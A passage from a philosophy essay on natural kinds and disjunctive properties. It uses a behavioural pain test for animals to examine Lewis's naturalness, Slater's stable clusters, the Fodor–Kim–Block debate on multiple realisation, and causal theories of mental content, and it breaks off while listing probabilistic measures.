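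### Naturalness as length of definition

The problem with grue was that there were two vocabularies and no reason to start from one rather than the other. David Lewis's theory supplies a reason. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) treats properties as classes of actual and possible things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, this means that for any set of things, however mixed, there is a property that belongs to exactly its members. There is a property of being a parsket, and one of being either this teapot or the planet Neptune. If properties are this abundant, we can't infer how alike two things are just from their sharing one.

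Lewis therefore held that a small number of properties are perfectly natural, and that others are natural to some lesser degree. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would rank far above being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. On his measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains, one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. An "or" now counts against a predicate only when it appears in a definition that starts from the perfectly natural properties. If greenness is a matter of how surfaces reflect light, a definition of "grue" has to include everything in the definition of "green", add the corresponding material for "blue", and define being examined before t, so green is much more natural than grue.

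To apply this to the pain test, we would have to define withdrawing, guarding, avoiding and paying for a painkiller in terms of properties such as charge and mass, which nobody can do. The definition of the whole list would still be longer than the definition of any single item, so "meets at least one of the four conditions" is less natural than "withdraws". But this doesn't help much, because the useful comparison is between the list and pain itself.

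How natural pain is depends on which properties we count as perfectly natural. If only the properties of fundamental physics qualify, a definition of pain would be enormously long. But the list is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that some moral realists may want to include goodness. A dualist who thinks that feelings are as basic as electric charge could likewise include painfulness. Pain would then have a one-word definition, and "spine-pain" would obviously be less natural. So we would have to settle whether feelings are basic before we could use this mark to evaluate a pain test.

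Ranking by length of definition also seems to go wrong for many ordinary categories. "Negatively charged or heavier than a proton" is short and puts electrons together with planets. "Rat" would take a very long definition, yet it supports many predictions about anatomy, diet and behaviour. A defender of Lewis could add a heavy penalty for each "or", but this would lower the ranking of "rat" more than that of the first predicate, because rats differ from one another in so many physical details that a definition would surely need a great many "or"s.

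Some philosophers would rather do without perfectly natural properties. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham try to rework Lewis's accounts of laws, counterfactuals and reference so that they don't need such properties. Lewis's theory does explain how "green" can be better than "grue" whatever language people speak. But for a category like "rat" or "pain", we need a criterion that works at the level where biologists and psychologists make predictions.

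### Clusters of properties

Many biological categories have no feature that every member must have. A tiger, for example, can lose a leg or be born without stripes. Richard Boyd holds that such a category consists of a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to do so. He calls these mechanisms "homeostatic", after the processes that keep a body's temperature and chemistry steady. For a species, they include interbreeding within the population and barriers to breeding with others. Because the mechanisms cause the properties to occur together, seeing some of the properties gives us grounds to expect the rest.

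Boyd's account requires a pattern of features and a cause of that pattern. Of the twenty wounded rats, sixteen guarded the foot, and eleven of those (69 percent) also crossed the chamber. None of the other four crossed. A cluster allows for exceptions, so the five that guarded the foot but didn't cross don't count against it. To look for a cause, a researcher could block one pathway in the rats' brains. If this stopped both the guarding and the crossing but didn't affect walking or drinking, the two behaviours would probably have a common cause.

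On this account, the four behaviours may well belong together in rats, but that does not justify the rule that any one of them is enough for pain. The severed spinal cord withdraws a leg without the other behaviours or the mechanism behind the cluster. The four animals that each passed on a different item without being in pain have no mechanism in common, so they form a gerrymandered group even though each showed a behaviour from the cluster.

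Carl Craver objects in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that identifying mechanisms is partly a matter of convention. Convention helps decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Suppose that a rat and a crab both have nerve cells that respond to damage, but process the signals in very different ways. A chemist who wants a drug that silences the nerve cells has reason to treat the two animals as having the same mechanism. A researcher who thinks that feeling depends on later processing has reason to separate them. If the two disagree about whether "pain" covers one kind of state or two, they can't settle it by appealing to the mechanism, because they know the same facts about it but are concerned with different parts of it.

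Craver also raises a regress. If a single kind of mechanism unifies a category, we need to know what unifies that kind, and if the answer is a further kind of mechanism, we can ask again. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, considers the reply that the regress might stop at something with a simple essence, such as a molecule with a fixed structure. He grants that this may sometimes work but sees little reason to expect it throughout biology, where the parts of a mechanism tend to be as varied as the whole. A further problem, which *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021) points out, is that nobody has fully spelled out what a homeostatic mechanism is.

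Slater thinks that mechanisms are neither enough for a good category nor necessary for one. A mechanism can be unreliable, so having one isn't enough. The thermostat in his guest room keeps the temperature steady only while it has power, so faulty wiring can leave his guests cold. Nor is a mechanism necessary, because some clusters of features hold together without one. Two species of fruit fly can be almost indistinguishable although they don't interbreed. Part of the reason may be that they inherited the same features and nothing has disturbed them since, and an absence of disturbance is hardly a mechanism.

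Slater therefore drops the mechanism and asks only that the cluster be stable. He explains the kind of stability he means with a group of friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, then Sarah and Tim are probably there too, however long they all stay. More exactly, let F be a cluster of properties, and let F1, F2 and so on be smaller groups of properties taken from it. To have the cluster, a thing needs a good many of the properties in F, though not necessarily all. Write "⇒" for "makes it probable that". Then F is stable in Slater's sense if, for anything x and for many of these smaller groups,

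(F1x ⇒ Fx) and (F2x ⇒ Fx) and ...

and if all this would still hold had circumstances been different. The different circumstances must be consistent with the laws of nature and with the probabilities themselves, and they must be relevant to the science in question.

Slater borrows an example of relevance from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists believed that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small band they descend from happened to lack type B. If the weather had been different twelve thousand years ago, a different band might have crossed from Siberia. An emergency room doctor can ignore that possibility. She needs a generalisation that would still hold if the patient had arrived earlier or received another drug, and the blood type generalisation would, even though it began as an accident.

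For the pain test, Slater's mark requires only data on how the four behaviours occur together and whether they still do when relevant circumstances change. If guarding predicts crossing in a bright chamber but not in a dim one, the cluster is less stable than it looked. The mark also counts against letting a single behaviour decide the test, because the smaller groups in Slater's definition each contain several properties, and withdrawal alone is a poor guide to the other three behaviours. A tester who followed Slater would wait for two or three of the four behaviours before expecting the rest.

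The drawback is that a cluster can be stable enough for one science and not for another. A species that natural selection is slowly splitting in two may be a good category for a vet but a bad one for someone studying its evolution over the next million years. Slater accepts this, and argues that even once we have fixed our purposes, we can still be wrong about which properties go together. The drawback seems acceptable for someone designing a test, since most tests have a purpose anyway.

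A more serious limitation is that a stable cluster of behaviours does not by itself show that an animal feels anything. If researchers find that the four behaviours form such a cluster in crabs, we can use some of them to predict others. But the cluster is also compatible with the hypothesis that crabs are in spine-pain, which would involve no feeling in them. To conclude that crabs feel anything, we need a further premise about what feeling does. Boyd's mechanisms could supply part of that premise if we knew which mechanism in rats produces feeling.

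### Parskets, spouses and jazz

All these marks assume that a good category should help us predict or explain something. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green question whether every category has to. They list four features that people look for in a definition:

- *Extensional adequacy*: the definition covers all and only the right things.
- *Criterial adequacy*: it gives the condition that makes them things of that kind.
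- *Motivational adequacy*: some theory or established practice explains why anyone would care whether a thing meets the condition.
- *Conjunctiveness*: if the condition has simpler parts, each part is necessary and together they are enough.

A definition can fail one of these tests and pass the others. "Parsket" covers exactly what its inventors say it covers, and being a parsnip or a basket is what makes something a parsket. It fails because nobody has any use for the category. "Husband or wife" may cover all spouses, but it is criterially inadequate, because what makes someone a spouse is being a partner in a marriage. We can explain both failures without appealing to the "or", so Kingsbury and McKeown-Green ask whether a disjunctive definition can ever be fully adequate.

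Kingsbury and McKeown-Green think it can, and their example is jazz. What counts as jazz has depended on accidents such as what interested journalists at *Downbeat* magazine in the late 1950s, and what players from the 1930s moved on to when the big bands broke up. The best definition is probably a long list, joined by "or", of genres such as swing and bop, or of features such as blue notes and the influence of Miles Davis. One might object that jazz is whatever suitable listeners respond to as jazz, a definition that needs no "or". They reply that this reverses the explanation, since people respond to the music as jazz because it is jazz.

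Kingsbury and McKeown-Green conclude that a disjunctive definition can suit an everyday category, which only has to match the way a community sorts things. Such a definition is suspect for a theoretical posit, something scientists introduce to explain and predict. Physicists posit electrons because one electron behaves much like another in the ways that matter to them. A definition joined by "and" lists properties that all the members share, which shows why grouping them might be useful, but a definition joined by "or" doesn't guarantee that they share any. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green give the example of a definition on which a trait is innate if a specialised learning device accounts for it, or if psychology has no explanation of how anyone acquired it. Even if this definition covers the right traits, we would want to know why a theory should treat them as one sort of thing.

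Definitions that require a combination of items from a list are less gerrymandered. If an animal had to show three of the four behaviours on the pain test, any two animals that passed would share at least two of them, whereas under the actual rule they may share none.

Goodman's puzzle limits how far we can rely on the preference for "and". Kingsbury and McKeown-Green say that logic alone can't turn a good conjunctive definition into a disjunctive one, provided that its parts are theoretically interesting properties. But someone who found grue and bleen interesting could give "green" a disjunctive definition and so regard green with suspicion. We therefore need to choose the properties by one of the other marks, perhaps Slater's, before we can conclude anything from how a definition joins them.

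### Which kind of category a test term names

Kingsbury and McKeown-Green admit that it is often hard to tell the two sorts of category apart. "Water" is an everyday word, and most of what we call water contains other substances. But many people would let chemists correct them about what is water, which suggests that even in everyday use the word is meant to pick out something chemists can investigate. "Pain" is similar. People used the word long before there was a science of pain, but they take back the claim that someone was in pain when they learn that the person was acting.

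We can ask how people would respond if the items on a list turned out to have little in common. If a musicologist showed that swing and bop share almost nothing, people would still call both of them jazz. If a physiologist showed that an animal's leg moved because of a severed spinal cord, the tester would stop counting the movement as a sign of pain. The tester was using the list to find something other than the listed items, so the standard for theoretical posits applies. By that standard, the four-item test is a poor definition of pain. It may also fail on criterial adequacy, since withdrawing a leg isn't what makes it true that an animal is in pain. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green think that disjunctive definitions of mental states, chairs and toothpicks generally have this fault, and that it would be better to define them all by their function.

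The same list can be acceptable for another purpose. Suppose a laboratory requires its staff to offer a painkiller to any animal that shows at least one of the four behaviours. The animals that qualify needn't share a state. The rule makes sense if withholding a painkiller from an animal in pain is much worse than giving one to an animal that doesn't need it, and "due a painkiller" is then an everyday category with a good motive behind it. But suppose the staff write "in pain" in the records, and someone later pools those records to find out which drug relieves pain best. The data will then include the frightened animals and the ones with stiff joints, and a drug that works well on sore animals may appear hardly to work at all.

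## Functional states with many physical realisers

A functional definition of a state describes what causes it and what it causes. In some household smoke alarms, for example, smoke weakens a small electric current through the air, and in others it scatters a beam of light. Both are smoke alarms because they make a noise when there is smoke. Similarly, a functional definition of pain describes its functional role, which is the pattern of causes and effects that makes a state count as pain, and leaves open what plays that role. The physical state that plays it in a given system is the realiser of pain in that system.

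### Writing the role down

David Lewis, who ranked properties by the length of their definitions, also gave the standard recipe for functional definitions, adapting a technique of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We begin with a theory that uses mental words freely. Suppose that our whole theory of pain in rats has three clauses:

1. Injury causes pain.
2. The smell of a cat causes fear.
3. Pain makes a rat cross a chamber for a painkiller, unless the rat is also afraid.

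The third clause has the feature that defeated the behaviourists, since what pain makes the rat do depends on another mental state. Write I for injury, S for the smell of a cat and C for crossing the chamber. Then replace "pain" with the variable p and "fear" with the variable f:

T(p, f) = (I causes p) and (S causes f) and (p without f causes C)

T contains no mental words. The claim that some pair of states fits it is called the Ramsey sentence of the theory. With "∃" for "there is", it reads:

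∃p ∃f T(p, f)

To define pain, we add that the animal x is in the first of the two states:

x is in pain = ∃p ∃f [T(p, f) and x is in p]

In the definition of fear, the last part becomes "x is in f". Neither definition uses the word "pain" or "fear", so both avoid the circularity that Chisholm and Geach found, and the definition of pain still takes account of fear's effects.

This fixes several faults in the behaviour lists. If each clause describes what usually happens in rats, a paralysed rat can be in pain, because it can be in the state that usually makes rats cross. A severed spinal cord that pulls back a leg is not in pain, because it has no state that would send an animal across a chamber. Animals could pass the four-item test on different items for unrelated reasons, but here a single state must have both the cause in clause 1 and the effect in clause 3. A functionalist can also deny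 that Block's look-up machine is intelligent, if the theory of intelligence requires inner states the machine lacks.

Suppose, though, that one clause is false, perhaps because laboratory rats have lost their fear of cats. Then no pair of states fits T, and by our definition no rat is ever in pain. Lewis proposed that a state should count if it fits most of the theory. With three clauses, that means (1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3), so the definition is disjunctive again. The proposal is also far too lenient for a theory this short. Injury causes bleeding, so a pair with bleeding as p fits the first two clauses, and bleeding would count as pain. If the theory had hundreds of clauses, a state would be much less likely to fit most of them by luck.

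Philosophers also disagree about what pain is under the definition. Lewis took "pain" to name the realiser, so that pain in humans is a particular state of the human nervous system. Many other functionalists take pain to be the property of being in some state or other that plays the role. They call this a second-order property, because having it consists in having another property.

### Too loose or too tight

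A simple machine could fit our three clauses. Suppose a crack in its casing closes one switch and a chemical sensor for cats closes another. The first switch drives the machine across the chamber unless the second is closed. Our definition implies that the machine is in pain whenever its casing cracks, which hardly anyone would accept.

Block argued in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) that the obvious response, lengthening the theory, leads to a dilemma. A loose specification of the role admits systems without minds, while a tight one excludes creatures with minds unlike ours.

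In his best-known example of a mindless system, Block imagines giving each of a billion people in China a radio and a short set of rules, so that together they control an artificial body. Each person does a small part of the work that goes on in someone's head. For an hour, the system has the same functional organisation as a human being. If that human would be in pain, the definition implies that the system is too, but Block doubts that it feels anything.

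We could exclude the billion people by adding details about human nerves or reaction times, but that would exclude octopuses as well. Even purely psychological details can have this effect. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, points out that if we define mental states by a total psychological theory, humans and Martians can't share any of them unless the whole theory is true of both. Suppose the theory includes the claim that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If Martians don't get anxious in this way, it follows that they have no pains, beliefs or desires. Lewis's allowance for near fits softens this result, but we would still have to decide how near the fit must be.

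Inputs and outputs raise the same difficulty. If the theory describes them in terms of limbs, it excludes creatures without limbs. If it only labels them "input 1" and "output 1", a rich enough person could manipulate a country's economy until its transactions matched the pattern of somebody's mental states, and the economy would have a mind according to the theory.

A functionalist can consistently accept that the billion people jointly feel pain. As with the look-up machine, Block has little argument against this except that it seems unlikely. Accepting that the two switches feel pain is less attractive, so the theory needs to be stricter. We could adjust it to fit people and severed spinal cords, where we are fairly sure of the answers, but many theories would agree about those cases and disagree about crabs, which are among the animals we wanted a test for.

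### Why Fodor rejects "N1 or N2"

A definition loose enough to cover several kinds of creature will usually allow several realisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and states of green slime in extraterrestrials as possible realisers of one mental state. In 1967 Putnam used this possibility, called multiple realisation, to argue against the theory that pain is a brain state. He argued that the theory requires one physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that nothing incapable of pain could be in. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would find such a state.

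Let N1 be the realiser of pain in humans and N2 its realiser in octopuses. A defender of the brain-state theory can reply that pain is the physical property "N1 or N2". Putnam said, without giving a reason, that nobody need take this reply seriously.

Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that a kind in a special science may not be a kind in physics. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology, and a kind is roughly a category that appears in a science's laws. "Moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower" is true of many things but appears in no law, so it isn't a kind. Fodor's example from economics is Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good, because people spend the worse coins and hoard the better ones. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which people have carried out with strings of wampum, with dollar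 bills and by signing cheques. Every exchange is a physical event, but a description of all possible exchanges in the language of physics would be "wildly disjunctive", and Fodor sees almost no chance that this disjunction would appear in any law of physics.

The argument for pain has the same form. Suppose that pain causes guarding, and that guarding is the movement G1 in humans and G2 in octopuses. The psychological law and the physical laws beneath it are:

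- Pain causes guarding.
- N1 causes G1.
- N2 causes G2.

The two physical laws imply that if an animal is in N1 or N2, then G1 or G2 follows. If this implication were also a law, "N1 or N2" would be a kind, but Fodor denies that it is a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. He doesn't think it is also a law that friction or sunlight on green plants produces heat or carbohydrates, though the statement is true. He admits that someone could call it a law, but they would then need a new account of what a kind is.

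His picture also explains why psychological laws have exceptions even if physical laws have none. If a third state, N3, realises pain in some animal but no physical law connects N3 with guarding, that animal will be in pain but not guard its wound. We could remove the exception by giving each realiser its own psychology, but we would lose the general statement about pain that psychology was meant to provide.

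### Kim's comparison with jade

Kim finds this argument circular as it stands. On Fodor's account, "N1 or N2" is not a kind because it doesn't appear in laws, and the statements that contain it aren't laws because it is not a kind. Kim agrees that such disjunctions don't belong in laws, but he wants an independent reason, which he draws from the example of jade.

Jadeite and nephrite are both called "jade", but they differ in chemical structure. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and all were green. We would take "jade is green" to be well confirmed. Then we check the records and find that every piece was jadeite. We now have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but Kim thinks we have none about nephrite. So "jade" isn't projectible, and "jade is green" is really two statements, only one of which we have tested.

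Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version of Kim's reasoning:

1. Suppose that 50,000 patients with arthritis took ibuprofen and it helped all of them.
2. Every one of these patients also has "arthritis or lupus".
3. If that disjunction were projectible, the records would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus.
4. It would follow that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, though none of the records concern lupus.

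Kim objects to disjunctive predicates only when the things on either side of the "or" are too different for evidence about one to support conclusions about the other. We can call emeralds "African or non-African emeralds" and still draw conclusions about the non-African ones from the African ones, because we have reason to think that all emeralds are alike in the relevant ways.

He then applies the lesson to pain, using humans, reptiles and Martians, for which humans and octopuses can stand in:

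1. Pain is the second-order property of having some state that plays the pain role.
2. N1 and N2 are the only states that play it.
3. Having one of N1 and N2 is simply having the property "N1 or N2", so pain is that property.
4. N1 and N2 are too different for findings about one to support predictions about the other.
5. So findings about human pain don't support predictions about octopus pain, and pain is no more a scientific kind than jade is.

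Kim directs the argument at functionalists like Fodor. They need pain to be a kind, so that psychology has its own laws, but they also need the disjunction "N1 or N2" not to be a kind, so that psychology doesn't reduce to physics. Kim replies that either both are kinds or neither is. Suppose we have established that random sharp pains cause anxiety in humans. They do so because of how human brains are wired, so Kim sees no reason to expect pain to cause anxiety in a creature with different wiring.

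He also supports this with an argument about causes. A particular pain's realiser causes everything that the pain causes, since otherwise pains would have powers that no physical process could account for. Sciences group things by their causal powers, so if N1 and N2 have different powers, science should put human pains and octopus pains in different groups.

On Kim's view there can be a science of human pain and a science of octopus pain, but no science of pain in general. The word "pain" would still have a meaning and apply correctly to both species, but it would not pick out a single property in nature. Block had asked what dogs' pains and people's pains have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share the same functional role, and that a functionalist has no right to ask for more. Someone who thinks that all pains are pains because they hurt can ask for more, but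 Kim replies that such a person would have rejected the reduction of pain to a physical state even if every species had the same realiser.

### Open lists and forces that make things alike

In a 1997 reply, Fodor distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. As Block reports it, jade is closed because nothing could be jade except jadeite and nephrite, the stones that are jade in the actual world. The list of realisers for pain is open because a silicon creature could be in pain, even if none ever exists. Fodor thought that Kim's comparison of pain with jade ignored this difference. Block replies that the difference strengthens Kim's case. If a list of two unlike minerals supports no predictions, an open-ended list should be even less likely to support any.

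Fodor also held that whether there are laws about pains depends on what the world is like, and Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes his remark that "only God gets to decide". This may just mean that we have to investigate. If random sharp pains turned out to cause anxiety in octopuses, birds and several other groups with very different brains, we would have some reason to expect the same in the next group, whatever Kim's premises imply. Loewer also finds a metaphysical reading of Fodor, on which the special sciences are independent of physics in the world itself and not only in what we can know, and he judges it "immensely implausible".

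Block replies to Kim that premise 4 is too strong, because the realisers of a mental state are unlikely to be completely different from one another. The laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job, which Block calls the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney films, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do either. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also push things that do the same job towards similar solutions. Eyes have evolved more than once, but every eye that forms an image needs a material clear enough to let light through without scrambling it.

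He therefore expects only some findings to carry over between realisers. One that does comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how far creatures extend what they have learnt about one thing to similar things. This tendency falls exponentially with psychological distance, so if it halves one step from the original example, it drops to a quarter at two steps and an eighth at three. Shepard found this pattern in pigeons judging colours and in people listening to Morse code, and he argued that a good engineer would build it into any creature that had to learn from experience.

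American pilots in the Second World War provide a contrasting example. In unpressurised aircraft their sinuses expanded, and some felt the pain of old dental work done without anaesthetic. This looks like an accident of how human nerves are arranged. Block wouldn't expect the same effect in a creature whose pain has a different realiser, unless the creature inherited it from an ancestor it shares with us.

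Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what we want to predict. "N1 or N2" may support predictions about learning but not about the effects of pressure on the sinuses. He disagrees with Kim even about jade. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, and there are a limited number of ways to make a stone look like that, so finding a million green pieces of jadeite gives us at least a little reason to expect nephrite to be green.

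This seems right to me as a correction to an all-or-nothing notion of kinds, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular finding about pain will carry over.

Block himself warns that evolutionary arguments are easy to construct. We can argue that any evolved creature's pain should distract it, so that it attends to the injury, but also that an animal with a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the pain while a bear is chasing it. Until someone tests octopuses, we can't tell which regularities in human pain come from its functional role and which come from the way human brains realise it.

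### Overlapping causal powers

Lenny Clapp (2001) defended disjunctive properties more directly. *The Subset View of Realization*, which raises five problems for the approach, lists him among its supporters. On the subset view, a mental property's causal powers are some of the powers of each of its realisers. This gives a condition for a legitimate disjunctive property: the properties joined by "or" must have causal powers in common, and the disjunctive property has just those shared powers. For N1 and N2, the condition is:

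powers(N1) ∩ powers(N2) is not empty

Here "∩" picks out what is on both lists. Suppose N1 can make an animal sweat, guard a wound and avoid the place where it was injured, while N2 can make an animal turn pale, guard a wound and avoid that place. Both can cause guarding and avoidance, so "N1 or N2" passes, and pain is the property with those two powers. "Negatively charged or one kilogram in mass" fails because the two properties share no powers. Negative charge enables a thing to repel electrons, while a mass of one kilogram gives it a certain resistance to being pushed.

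Clapp also objected that Kim's verdict would apply to almost all properties, because nearly all of them come in more specific versions. A red thing is scarlet, crimson or some other shade. A thing that weighs between one and two kilograms has some exact weight in that range. Glass and ice are both rigid, though different forces hold their parts in place. If different realisers always meant different kinds, redness, rigidity and most other properties would split into separate kinds, just as pain does. N1 would split too, since no two human brains are exactly alike, and Kim would lose his science of human pain.

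Kim can answer that he objects only to disjunctions of very unlike things, and that scarlet and crimson are alike enough. That protects redness, but his causal argument infers a difference in kind from a difference in the realisers' powers, and scarlet and crimson things differ in their powers. A bull's-eye detector set to scarlet will respond to scarlet things but not to crimson ones. To save redness, Kim has to allow that things can belong to one kind because they share some powers, which is what Clapp's condition requires.

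But the condition is easy to meet. Jadeite and nephrite can both scratch softer stones, so jade meets it too. If guarding and avoidance are the only powers that N1 and N2 share, and our definition of pain already included both, then we can't predict anything from calling an octopus's state "pain" that we hadn't already used to identify it. Block makes a similar point on Kim's behalf about sleeping pills. Two chemically different drugs both cause sleep, but this alone gives us little reason to think that if one causes cancer, the other does too.

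In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma about multiple realisation, which Rosenberg (2001) reports in *Comments and criticism on multiple realization and the special sciences*. If the realisers share a causal feature that explains how they perform their function, we can reduce the mental state to that feature. If they share none, there are no empirical laws about the state. Rosenberg calls the dilemma unreal and says that Shapiro has overlooked the main source of multiple realisation in nature. Block's graded kinds also allow a third option, in which realisers share several partial similarities but no single feature that explains everything.

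### How common multiple realisation is

In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett describe belief in widespread multiple realisation as central to the received view of the special sciences. The early evidence for it in psychology was thin. Fodor wrote in 1974 that there were no firm data for more than the roughest match between types of mental state and types of brain state, but this shows only that nobody had found a closer match. Block mentions that people sometimes recover abilities after a brain injury, apparently by using other parts of the brain, and that reading works differently in different people's brains. He adds that recent results seemed to challenge the usual view of how adaptable the brain is.

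Shapiro and Thomas Polger have since argued that genuine cases of multiple realisation are much rarer than philosophers assumed. In the blog post *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they write that multiple realisation can't explain why the special sciences are independent, because it isn't widespread. They count two things as realising a function in different ways only if they differ in how they do the job. A smoke alarm that uses an electric current and one that uses a beam of light meet this requirement, but two alarms that differ only in the colour of their casing don't, because the colour has nothing to do with how they detect smoke. Many supposed examples of multiple realisation show only that brains differ somehow.

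They apply this standard to an experiment on newborn ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could later see with it, though less sharply than usual. The rewired tissue had developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much like those in the normal visual area. So the ferrets may have the usual realiser of sight in an unusual place, rather than a new realiser. Where the tissue did differ, their sight differed as well.

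One experiment on ferrets can't settle how octopuses feel pain, if they do. Octopuses and humans are only very distantly related, so comparing their brains is a more promising way to find a second realiser than comparing the brains of two mammals. Researchers would have to identify the process that plays the pain role in each animal and show that the two processes work differently. If they worked the same way, "N1 or N2" would be like "African or non-African emerald", a long name for one kind of thing. Kim's argument that pain splits into separate kinds would then fail for these animals, and so would Putnam's argument that pain can't be a single physical state in both.

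## Fixing content by causes, conditions and probabilities

Fodor and Kim disagreed about whether "N1 or N2" is a single kind of state. Theories of content have to explain why a symbol doesn't mean a disjunction of its causes, such as "dog or fox". The crude causal theory can't explain this because on that theory the symbol X means whatever causes it. An obvious repair is to let only some of the causes determine the meaning. Several philosophers have tried to pick these out by the circumstances in which they operate, or by how reliably they trigger the symbol.

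### Normal conditions

A tree usually adds one ring to its trunk each year, so a stump with twelve rings means the tree lived for twelve years. A tree may add no ring in a very harsh year, but we can still say that twelve rings mean twelve years if conditions were normal. The philosopher Dennis Stampe appealed to conditions in this way in a 1977 paper that helped start the modern debate about causal theories. For the symbol X, normal conditions might include good light, a short distance, a clear view, and a brain free of drugs and electrodes. If only the causes that operate in such conditions fix what X means, the fox at dusk and a dose of LSD don't count. X then means "dog", and taking the fox for a dog is a mistake.

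One theory holds that a symbol means whatever causes it in normal conditions. Fodor raised two objections to this theory in 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs. Suppose that only dogs cause the symbol X in normal conditions. Everything that causes X in those conditions is also a dog in good light at a short distance, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the meaning "dog" to "dog in good light at a short distance". If X had the longer meaning, someone who applied it to a dog at dusk would be mistaken.

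The other objection is that even if X means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think that it means "dog" at dusk. Foxes cause X at dusk, so X could mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light, in which case the person who sees the fox makes no mistake. Symbols don't normally change their meaning with the light, but a theory of content has to explain why they don't, so a defender of normal conditions can't simply assume it.

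It is also hard to say which conditions are normal. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, points out that people may need good light to recognise tubas but need darkness to recognise stars. We can choose suitable conditions for a symbol if we know what it is about, but the theory needs those conditions to determine what it is about. A defender could instead pick, for example, the conditions in which the symbol has the fewest kinds of cause. But for X these might be the conditions of a collie show, where only collies cause it, and X would then mean "collie".

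### The learning period

On the account Dretske began with in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a sign carries the information that a dog is present only if the probability of a dog, given the sign, is exactly 1. Ryder shows how demanding this is with a thermometer that may have a hole in its tube. If some of the alcohol can leak out, the column may stand at the 10-degree mark when the temperature is 12 degrees. Strictly, the column then indicates only a very long disjunction: the tube is intact and it is 10 degrees, or the tube has a hole of a certain size and it is 12 degrees, and so on. Perception can go wrong in even more ways.

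Dretske therefore required the perfect connection only while a person is learning. A teacher shows the learner dogs at close range, keeps foxes and stuffed dogs away, and continues until X responds to dogs. X then means "dog", so if a fox triggers it later, the learner has made a mistake.

One objection is that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for some time before they settle on the correct use, if they ever do. A blurred boundary might be acceptable, since many real boundaries are blurred. But if children make mistakes throughout the learning period, the theory will count the causes of those mistakes as part of the word's meaning wherever we draw the line.

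Fodor also objected that the theory ignores what would have happened if the lessons had gone differently. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, applies to X as follows:

1. During training the learner sees dogs and no foxes, so dogs cause every occurrence of X.
2. The day after training ends, a distant fox causes X. According to the theory, this is an error.
3. If the learner had seen the same fox in the same light the day before, it would have caused X then too.
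4. So the training produced a learner who responds with X to dogs and to foxes like this one.
5. We therefore have as much reason to say that the learner acquired a symbol for "dog or fox" as to say that the learner acquired one for "dog".

Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant to teach "dog", since a naturalistic theory can't appeal to anyone's intentions.

We could avoid step 3 by counting only the things that actually caused X during training. Ryder attributes a view like this to Jesse Prinz. If someone acquires a concept from Monarch butterflies, the concept is about Monarchs, even if Viceroys look the same and trigger it later. Dretske can't easily adopt this reply because he also counts things that could have caused the symbol during learning. The reply deals well enough with foxes, but good light and images of dogs on the learner's retinas were also present at every lesson, so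 the history of the lessons doesn't explain why X means "dog" rather than one of these. It also doesn't explain why X means "dog" rather than "spaniel" if all the dogs happened to be spaniels.

### Counting dogs and foxes

Neither proposal takes account of how often dogs trigger X compared with foxes. Suppose that a person meets 80 dogs and 20 distant foxes. Of the dogs, 72 trigger X, and of the foxes, 6 do. Nothing else triggers it. We can now ask how likely X is given a certain kind of animal, or how likely that kind of animal is given X:

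| Possible meaning | P(X given the animal) | P(the animal given X) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 72/80 = 0.90 | 72/78 = 0.92 |
| distant fox | 6/20 = 0.30 | 6/78 = 0.08 |
| dog or distant fox | 78/100 = 0.78 | 78/78 = 1 |

"Dog" has the highest figure in the middle column, and the disjunction has the highest in the last. So we get the answer we want if X means whatever is most likely to trigger it, but not if X means whatever is most likely to be present when X occurs.

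The result in the last column doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A disjunction is never less probable than one of its parts, so widening the meaning never lowers the figure, and "animal" also scores 1.

The middle column has the opposite fault, because narrowing the meaning often raises the figure. Suppose the person saw 60 of the 80 dogs close up in good light, and all 60 triggered X, as did 12 of the other 20. "Dog close up in good light" then scores 1, which beats the 0.90 for "dog". Fodor used much the same rival meaning against the appeal to normal conditions. Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions, and argues that we can't solve it by choosing a suitable level of correlation for each symbol, since we would have to know the symbol's content to choose the level.

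### Which measures can select "dog"

A better measure might avoid both faults. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine theories that use only a set of candidate causes and their probabilities, which they call purely probabilistic causal theories. They start with four types. Applied to our example, X means "dog" if and only if:

- *Certainty*: P(dog given X) = 1, or, in another version, P(X given dog) = 1.
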